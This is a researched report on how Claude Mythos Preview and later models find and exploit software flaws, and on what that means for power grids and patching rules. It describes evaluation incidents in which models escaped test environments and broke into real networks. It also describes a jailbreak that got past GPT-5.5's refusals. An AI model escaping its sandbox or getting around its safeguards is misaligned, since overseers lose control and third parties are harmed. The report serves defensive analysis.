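# How critical infrastructure and the crypto industry reacted to Claude Mythos Preview

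## What was Claude Mythos Preview, and why did it alarm operators of critical systems?

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude chatbots, announced on 7 April 2026 and chose not to put on general sale. Although it is a general-purpose model, it reads and writes software well enough to find security flaws in widely used programs and build working attacks on them. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Over the next two months, trade magazines, law firms, security bodies and writers on crypto security described what such a model would mean for power grids, hospitals and decentralized finance (DeFi), which provides lending, trading and other financial services through programs on a blockchain. The main worry in much of that writing was that attackers would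 now move faster than these sectors can repair their software.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at this work, and it listed banking, medical records, logistics and power grids among the things that run on flawed software. Bloomberg Government reported in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the US Treasury on the day of the announcement to make sure they knew about the risk from Mythos and models like it.

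Anthropic held the model back because a tool for finding flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. No rule required it to do so. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the document of test results and risk assessments that accompanies a major release, that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical account that Anthropic's researchers published the same day, attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If that is right, any laboratory that keeps making such improvements will eventually produce a model with the same skill, and withholding one model does little more than delay its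 spread. Anthropic presented Glasswing as a way to use that delay, with eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations using the model to find and fix flaws in important software before other models caught up. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic was still withholding the model six weeks later. In its May follow-up to *Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing models of this kind. In June it released another model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had deliberately set that model's cybersecurity safeguards on the cautious side.

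### Flaws, fixes and the time between them

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what it should not, and an exploit is working code, or a sequence of steps, that takes advantage of it. For example, suppose an office building's doors are controlled by a program that looks up the number on each badge staff tap. Its programmer assumed that no number would be longer than ten digits, and a longer one makes the program fail and leave the door unlocked. That mistake is a vulnerability, and a gadget that sends the badge reader an eleven-digit number is an exploit.

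The mistake is a zero-day while the program's maintainers do not know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it. Once they learn of it, they write and publish a correction, called a patch, but each door remains vulnerable until the building's manager installs it. During that time the flaw is an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that has a fix but remains open on systems that have not installed it. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one, notice that the new one checks the length of the number, and work out what to send to a door that still runs the old one.

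The US standards agency NIST defines operational technology (OT) as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Examples include the computers that control substations, turbines and pumps. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds or moves assets according to its code. NIST's *Smart contract* entry specifies that every computer that runs the program must arrive at the same result.

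### What Anthropic reported

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability, and let it work. They ran many copies, each starting from a different file, to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. Then they had another copy filter out trivial or wrong reports.

The most widely reported result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that often runs firewalls and routers. The flaw allowed an attacker to remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to ordinary internet connections. A crash is much less serious than a takeover, but repeatedly crashing a firewall can bring down the network behind it. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that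 found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. Its age is evidence of how thoroughly the model searches, but the researchers did not rate it critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

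A less famous but more serious finding was in FreeBSD, a separate operating system. The model found a 17-year-old flaw that let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service, and it wrote the exploit with no human help after the first request. The model's main advance over its predecessor was in exploiting flaws, which is a different skill from finding them. Claude Opus 4.6, until then Anthropic's strongest model, had found a batch of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partial control in 29 more attempts.

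The 181 successes measure how reliably the model can turn a known weakness into an attack, not how many flaws it found in Firefox. The system card describes 250 trials, five from each of 50 groups of crashes. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which the model picked out as the most promising wherever it started. When the testers removed those two, it still did better than the older models, and it used four distinct flaws across both versions of the test.

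Hospital and utility operators may have found an anecdote about people without security expertise as unsettling as the scores. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

### Why the patched flaws matter most to slow patchers

The Linux tests drew less attention than the OpenBSD ones but probably deserved more, since Linux runs most of the world's servers. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 vulnerabilities in the Linux core, all made public in 2024 and 2025, and asked which looked exploitable. It chose 40. They then asked for an exploit for each, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. They described two of the exploits in detail, both of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. One took half a day and cost under $1,000.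 The other, which had to combine two flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

The model worked from a flaw's public identifier and a pointer to the code change that fixed it, both of which anyone can look up on the day a patch appears. The researchers estimated that the same job had usually taken a skilled person days to weeks.

This most affects organisations that install fixes late. A zero-day threatens everyone who runs the program, and Glasswing exists to find such flaws before attackers do. But each flaw that Glasswing's members find and fix becomes an N-day for everyone who has not yet installed the patch, which attackers can study to locate the weakness. Carlini and colleagues called N-days more dangerous in some ways, because the only delay between a flaw's announcement and mass attacks is the time an attacker needs to build the exploit. Organisations that patch monthly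 or wait for a planned shutdown have been relying on that delay.

Organisations have been taking longer to patch known vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the telecommunications company Verizon's yearly breach report, put the median time to patch a vulnerability fully at 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The 13,000 organisations in the data had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38%. NCSC New Zealand, that country's cyber security centre, contributed to an analysis in which attackers still successfully exploited vulnerabilities up to two years after their publication.

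An organisation that patches on day 43 is exposed for 29 days if building an exploit takes two weeks, and for 42 days if it takes one day. The extra 13 days matter, but the organisation was already open to a competent attacker for most of those 42 days. The larger change is probably in how many flaws are worth attacking. A specialist who needs weeks for each exploit has to be selective, so a hospital running an obscure, out-of-date program could hope that nobody would bother. It has less reason to hope so when an exploit costs $2,000 and takes a day.

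Patching was already slow before Mythos Preview existed. Verizon's incidents ran from November 2024 to October 2025, and its analysts blamed the delays on the growing number of vulnerabilities that security teams have to sort through. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that exploited flaws had by then overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into systems, at 31% of breaches. It also says attackers were already using AI to cut the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours, so by its account Mythos Preview sped up an existing trend.

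Carlini and colleagues advised shortening patch cycles by switching on automatic updates where possible, treating security fixes as urgent, and designing fixes that install without a restart. This is easy for a laptop but much harder for equipment that its owner can stop only a few times a year.

### Limits of the evidence

Anthropic disclosed that its Firefox tests ran without the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hostile web page away from the rest of the computer. Opus 4.6 was tested under the same conditions, so the comparison between the two models holds, but the 181 successes cannot be counted as successful attacks on someone browsing the web. Anthropic also reported an exploit that chained four vulnerabilities to escape a browser's sandbox, but withheld the details because the flaws were still unpatched.

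On Linux, the model did not produce a working remote exploit, the result that would have worried people most. It found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the system's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. The Linux exploits that did work require an attacker who already has some access to the machine. The two published ones also require a network-administration permission that most well-secured machines switch off, although Anthropic said it was reporting others of similar complexity that need no special permission. The model may have drawn on memory, since these flaws had been public for over a year and in a few cases it referred to exploit guides that other people had already published. The researchers doubted that memory explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws.

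Outsiders could check very little of this in April because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, and describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which reveal nothing about the contents but let it prove later that it already had the documents at the time. Its claim to have thousands of serious findings was partly extrapolated from 198 reports that outside contractors had reviewed by hand, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic's disclosure ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws out of 26,153 findings.

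For grids, hospitals and DeFi, the most important limit is the choice of targets. The products Anthropic named in April were all general-purpose software: operating systems, a video library and a browser. None was a grid control system, medical device or smart contract. A programme page, Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, does refer to thousands of zero-days "across critical infrastructure", but in the announcement itself Anthropic claimed flaws in every major operating system and browser and in "a range of other important pieces of software". The closest it came to naming an embedded device was in May, when it described a flaw in wolfSSL, a general-purpose cryptography library used in billions of devices.

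The sectors are still exposed, since hospitals and utilities run Linux servers and web browsers like everyone else, and an intruder in the office network may be close to reaching the equipment. The April results did not show whether the model would do as well against the equipment itself. Dragos, an industrial security firm that joined Glasswing to try the model on its own products, pointed out that most AI vulnerability research had dealt with ordinary IT systems. The system card included only one test on operational technology, a simulated network run by outside testers, and the model did not complete the attack within the computing budget they gave it.

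## How far did independent tests bear out the alarm?

The most detailed outside tests came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its results supported Anthropic's central claim that Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack without human help. They did not show that it could do so while someone was trying to stop it. Newer models had passed harder tests by December 2026, but AISI had still not published results from a test on a network that people were defending.

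### Two simulated networks

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with vulnerabilities that an attacker has to exploit in sequence. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. An AI agent starts inside it with no passwords. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps. Along the way, the agent has to map the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out what unfamiliar programs do. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

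The other range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The attacker has to get through ordinary office IT before reaching the controls.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, but AISI cautioned that this doesn't necessarily show the model is weak at attacking operational technology, because it got stuck in the IT sections.

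Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A higher limit would probably have helped. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven earlier models on the same two ranges, found that each tenfold increase in computing brought roughly the same amount of extra progress, and that the gains had not levelled off.

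In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, identifies this checkpoint as the one that Glasswing members had received on 7 April. If that is right, AISI's widely reported April score understated the capabilities of the model those organisations already had.

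Ten attempts are too few to say how reliable either version was. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so luck may explain some of the rise from three to six. The Cooling Tower result shows that a model could complete an industrial scenario, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often it would.

### Better-defended targets

AISI acknowledged that its ranges differ from real networks. They had no active defenders or defensive tools, the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and it had network access from the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once inside, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

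The free network access is probably the least serious of these differences, since real intruders can often get that far with a stolen password. The missing alarms matter more, because an agent on the range can try a hundred passwords on a server and carry on, while on a monitored network the first ten might get its machine cut off. Failing seven of ten attempts also does an attacker little harm on a range, where no defender learns from the failures. But many organisations have nobody watching their logs overnight, and for them the undefended range may be fairly realistic.

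Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested 18 models against a defended corporate network in a study published in September, which The Next Web describes in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The firm scored the models from traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors rather than from the models' own reports. Given a stolen employee login, Claude Mythos took administrator control every time. It was also the only model to pass the harder version, in which it had to break in from outside without a login and take over the system that manages the network's accounts.

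Booz Allen has an interest in the result, since it launched a product for disrupting AI attacks alongside the study. It later revised the rankings in an addendum to its report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). The ranking may matter less than how much Claude Sonnet 5 improved with an attack harness, software that links a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task. Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13 points, against 80 for Mythos, but rivalled Mythos when the firm connected it to the harness. If other models respond the same way, withholding the strongest one protects people less than its lead in the table implies.

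AISI published its own harder test on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no planted route in, so a model had to find its own. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, which suggests that the range was not too easy.

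Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that the public would encounter. Zero Energy therefore addresses the complaint that earlier ranges were badly secured, but not that they were undefended. It also provides no direct evidence about Mythos Preview, since AISI had yet to test other companies' models on it. Cooling Tower still seems to be the best public evidence on industrial equipment, because Zero Energy imitates a corporate network.

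The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had advised AISI on its harder ranges, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

Some evidence from real networks comes from accidents. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. A July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was more sophisticated. According to Booz Allen, a model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another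 organisation's live network. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident of its own, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. These cases do not give a success rate, but they show that the models can break into real systems as well as simulations.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

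Epoch AI examined whether Mythos Preview was a jump in cyber capability or a continuation of the existing trend. Its 11 June review combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them measuring how well a model builds exploits, into a single index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), at a level the trend would have reached around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

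Some sceptics said the two models were about equal. Epoch AI thought this was an understandable mistake, because some comparisons used the early checkpoint and others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Newer benchmarks separated them. ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd, tests whether a model can write working exploits for 41 patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on 21 of the 41. No other model did so on any of them under the same conditions.

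The review is less independent than it looks. Epoch AI names four benchmarks behind much of the jump: ExploitBench, a similar test called ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's own smart-contract benchmark. Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview on all of these except the ranges, although the ExploitBench team checked that benchmark's results and transcripts. The scores are still useful evidence, and a later government assessment put the average for the most capable models on ExploitBench at 20 of 41, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure. But the review depends more on AISI's tests for independent evidence than their single entry among fifteen would suggest.

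The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was weaker. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark that was still hard enough to be informative, so it counted published flaws at 21 notable organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise could reflect a better model or more searching, which Glasswing's credits paid for. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one.

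The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI took this as a sign that older models were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left for any tool to find. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers, but said it had not found any entirely new classes of vulnerability.

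Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's improvement in finding flaws was probably mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Both follow from the model's skill at exploitation, because it can check a suspected flaw by building the attack. These gains could still matter a lot in practice if human reviewers are the bottleneck. The Next Web found Booz Allen's evidence on this point hard to interpret. Booz Allen's report gives all nine frontier models a score of zero on a real, unseen flaw in a large library, but also says that only Anthropic's models spotted it and only Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it.

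AISI also tracks progress over time, using a suite of self-contained hacking tasks. It measures each task's length by how long a human expert would need, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, but AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of faster progress. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could no longer use the suite to find the model's limit.

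The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that the abilities of recent models are in line with long-term trends and do not reflect a sudden jump. One of its examples is an early-2025 forecast of software engineering benchmark scores that proved largely accurate. Steady improvement in general skill can still look like a sudden leap in completed attacks, because a long attack fails if any step fails. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time, with no second tries, it will complete the attack about 3% of the time. At 97% per step, it will complete the attack about 38% of the time.

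### How quickly other models caught up

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Within about a month, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could finish The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and a later round of tests raised that to 3. On AISI's hardest self-contained tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that anyone could already use GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT.

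OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and gave less restricted versions only to vetted defenders. But in six hours, AISI's researchers developed a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypasses its refusals, and it worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated its protections, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final ones were effective.

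Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview, on 9 June. According to the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to invited Glasswing members, and that limit was still in place when AISI's test incident came to light, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released it broadly but restricted its strongest cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

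Open-weight models pose a different kind of risk because anyone can download and modify them, and their developers cannot monitor users, block accounts or withdraw a released model. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on self-contained tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. The *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached the same conclusion. A full run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model.

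AISI cautioned that this lag did not predict when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's jump. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave an early indication that same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leaders. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and on ExploitBench it never managed to run code of its choice. But it finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which no model had done before April. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot then published the weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported.

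Moonshot was more careful with the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October. It removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates to 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the weakened version was still far more capable at hacking than the one it replaced.

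### Scoring two predictions

Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, predicted that capabilities like Mythos Preview's would be widely available within months. Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share threat warnings, expected such tools to proliferate by late 2026. Whether they were right depends partly on what counts as available.

| Model | Time after the Mythos Preview announcement | Who could use it | Evidence of ability |
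|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 1 month or less | The public, with safeguards | Finished The Last Ones in 2, later 3, of 10 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 months | The public, with safeguards | Same class as Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic |
| Kimi K3 | About 4 months | Anyone, as a download | Finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 months | The public, with safeguards | Solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs |
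| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 7 months | Anyone, as a download | 81% on a hacking test where its predecessor scored 33% |

Arora's prediction was right by June if a public product with safeguards counts as available. If an attacker must be able to run the model unmonitored, the best candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Seven months is still "within months", but this case is less certain because a score on one hacking test does not show that the model matches Mythos Preview on a full network attack. Kimi K3 came earlier but was clearly weaker. A hospital worried about unrestricted attack tools therefore had until roughly the autumn to prepare, rather than June.

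Health-ISAC's forecast holds up better, because it allowed more time and the strongest downloadable model appeared around late 2026. By then, several companies were selling models that could complete AISI's original test. Anthropic's first estimate of its lead was too long, at least if GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra counts as similar. By 22 May, Cheng and colleagues had shortened the outlook and expected models of this level to be widely available in 6 to 12 months, a range that began in late November.

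Neither prediction was about how many attacks would follow. By 22 September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks, according to Martin. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, still expected AI-enabled attacks to grow, because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can.

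## What did it mean for power grids?

For power companies, the danger from Mythos-class models depended more on whether an attacker could reach their control equipment than on how quickly they could patch it. Aaron Larson's *Project Glasswing: What Power Companies and Grid Operators Need to Know* (2026), published in April by the trade magazine POWER, warned that AI could now find vulnerabilities faster than people could patch them. Specialists in operational technology who wrote about Mythos in June agreed that the threat was growing, but doubted that patching would be enough to protect grids.

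### Larson's reasons and advice

Larson, the magazine's executive editor, claimed that few industries have as many weaknesses at once as the grid, not that any one of them was unique. Utilities run control software written years or decades ago, often before security was a main concern. They are connecting more equipment to networks, including smart meters and solar inverters, and each addition brings code that may contain flaws. Patching can require a planned outage, the vendor's cooperation and regulatory approval, so it can take months or years. A successful attack can cut off people's electricity, as happened in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016.

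The fifth reason, that staff may be running AI tools without approval, is the weakest. It has little to do with what Mythos Preview can do. Larson's evidence is that the security company CrowdStrike found more than 1,800 AI applications across all its customers, many of them unapproved. The article later describes all 1,800 as unauthorised.

The point about old software is stronger. Larson reasoned that a model able to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD could very likely find flaws in ageing utility systems, which have had much less scrutiny. That is plausible but uncertain, because Anthropic's researchers gave the model OpenBSD's source code, and makers of control equipment seldom publish theirs. Finding new flaws may also matter less than it seems, because a controller that nobody has updated since 2009 probably has publicly known flaws that an attacker could use instead.

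Larson recommended eight actions. Three would get fixes to utilities sooner:

- shorten patching schedules, and use compensating controls such as network segmentation where a quick patch is impossible
- ask vendors whether they scan their products with AI and how quickly they issue patches
- assign staff to follow what Project Glasswing publishes

Another three would help a utility see what is happening on its own networks:

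- list all its software, including firmware and third-party components
- bring its separate monitoring systems together
- use AI tools to detect and respond to attacks

Larson's last two recommendations were that utilities treat existing reliability standards as a minimum, and that they train grid engineers in security and security staff in industrial systems. The inventory is probably the most useful of the eight, since a utility can't tell whether a patch matters to it without knowing what it runs.

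### From the office to the substation

To disconnect a power line, an operator in a control centre selects a circuit breaker on a screen. The SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software that supervises grid equipment, then sends a command to a small computer in the substation, which opens the breaker. The same computer sends voltage and current measurements back to the control centre.

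The office network, which handles things like email and billing, is often connected to the control network, even though nobody needs it to open a breaker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, advises operators to look for links to corporate systems, cloud services, vendors who log in remotely, and other utilities. Some of the traffic may cross radio, satellite or telephone-company networks that the utility does not control. The two networks may also share less visible services, such as the directory that checks passwords, the backup system or the source of the correct time.

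Each of these can give an attacker a way in. An intruder might steal an employee's password with a fake email, use it to enter the office network, and find a remote-access server that engineers use to reach the control centre. From there the intruder could try to take over a SCADA machine and send commands to substations. Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger (2026), who work for the industrial security firm infraone, warn in *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* that permanent remote connections of this kind rarely appear on the diagrams companies use to plan their defences.

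Closing a flaw along that path can take a long time even when a patch exists. If the flaw is in a SCADA server's operating system, the operating system's maker first publishes a patch. The SCADA vendor may then have to certify it, because a patch that crashes the control software could leave operators unable to monitor the grid. The utility then tests the patch itself, gets approval from its operations and safety staff, and schedules the installation. In hot weather or before a storm, the utility may decide that changing a working system is riskier than leaving the flaw unpatched.

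Larson hoped that AI could shorten this process by writing patches as well as finding flaws, and noted that a leading Linux maintainer had judged some AI-written patches good. That would help with the first step, but much less with certification, testing and outages, which account for a lot of the delay. Some equipment will never get a patch because its firmware cannot be updated or its maker no longer exists.

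### What a Linux exploit gives an attacker

Larson's most specific technical claim was about Mythos Preview's Linux exploits, which the article called "exactly the kind of attack path" that could compromise a utility's SCADA system.

The Linux exploits would be only one part of an attack on a grid. Since they start from an ordinary user's account, they become useful only after the attacker has entered the control network and logged in to a vulnerable Linux computer. Getting that far may be the hard part for an outsider. Many SCADA servers also run Windows, where Linux exploits don't work.

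Two other results make the complete path more believable than the Linux example does. The FreeBSD exploit needed no account on the target, and a later version of Mythos Preview sometimes completed Cooling Tower, AISI's undefended industrial simulation.

An attacker who controls a SCADA machine must also know what to do with it. Opening one breaker may have little effect if electricity can flow by another route. According to an account of research by the industrial security firm Dragos, reposted on longform.social, a group called Kamacite scanned American industrial control devices for four months and mapped specific control loops. A capable model might shorten that work, but the April tests did not measure whether it would.

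Larson's figures on speed and volume are harder to connect to Mythos because they describe attacks from before Anthropic announced the model. They come from two companies that sell security products. Palo Alto Networks reported that the fastest AI-assisted attacks took 25 minutes from first access to data theft, and CrowdStrike reported that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% in a year.

The 25-minute figure is also a reason to improve monitoring rather than to patch faster, because the 25 minutes begin once the attacker is already inside. In the article, Larson cites the figure as evidence that the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it has "effectively collapsed", and so as a reason to patch faster. But a utility that cut its patching time in half would still have 25 minutes to notice an intruder.

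Larson also cited a Palo Alto Networks finding that in 75% of breaches, the victim's logs contained signs of the attack, but they were scattered across separate tools and nobody acted on them in time. This supports combining monitoring in the office network. It may be less relevant to control equipment, since Solsona Zea and colleagues say many plants have no dedicated monitoring there. Those plants would have to start collecting signals before they could combine them.

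### How long the rules let a utility wait

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. *CIP-007-6* includes its patching rule and covers control systems in NERC's categories for high or medium impact on the grid. At least once every 35 days, a utility must check which newly released security patches apply to its equipment. Within 35 days of finishing that check, it must install each applicable patch, write a dated plan for dealing with the flaw, or revise an existing plan.

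The longest wait occurs when a patch comes out just after a check. Mythos Preview built both of its published Linux exploits in under a day. With one day as a cautious estimate, the timetable looks like this:

| Day | What the utility must do | What an attacker could have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet, because it has just finished a check | The patch, to study |
| 1 | Nothing yet | A working exploit |
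| 35 | Finish checking whether the patch applies | The exploit for 34 days |
| 70 | Have installed the patch or written a plan | The exploit for 69 days |
| After 70 | Carry out the plan by its own deadline | The exploit until the utility deals with the flaw |

The last row matters most because the 70-day limit applies only to making a decision, and the flaw itself can lawfully stay open for much longer. Under NERC's guidance, there is "no maximum timeframe" for completing a plan, because the work may have to wait for a planned outage. The deadline can be an event, such as the next scheduled outage that lasts at least two days, and a manager can approve an extension.

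The 70-day period may also start late. A utility can name its SCADA vendor, rather than the maker of the operating system, as the source it watches for patches. If the vendor takes 30 days to certify a Linux fix, the 70 days begin after that, and the utility may not have to install the fix or write a plan until day 100. An attacker can start working from the original Linux patch on the first day.

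Halving both steps would not solve the problem, because a 35-day limit would still leave an attacker 34 days with a one-day exploit. Only same-day patching would remove most of the advantage, and much of this equipment cannot be patched that fast. Shorter deadlines would still help with machines that a utility can safely restart, by reducing the number of days on which an attack could succeed.

The comparison also makes the rule look worse than it is. NERC says the rule does not strictly require utilities to install every patch. A utility's plan can involve switching off the vulnerable service or blocking access to it, which may take only an afternoon. One such change can protect against several flaws. The one-day figure comes from Linux flaws that Anthropic chose to describe, not from SCADA software, and attackers cannot use an exploit against a machine they cannot reach.

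A commentary on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, complains instead that the rule ignores how dangerous a flaw is, so a utility has to deal with trivial flaws on the same timetable as serious ones. If AI greatly increases the number of patches, this could become a bigger problem than the deadlines, because staff would have more paperwork on minor flaws just when they most needed to concentrate on the serious ones.

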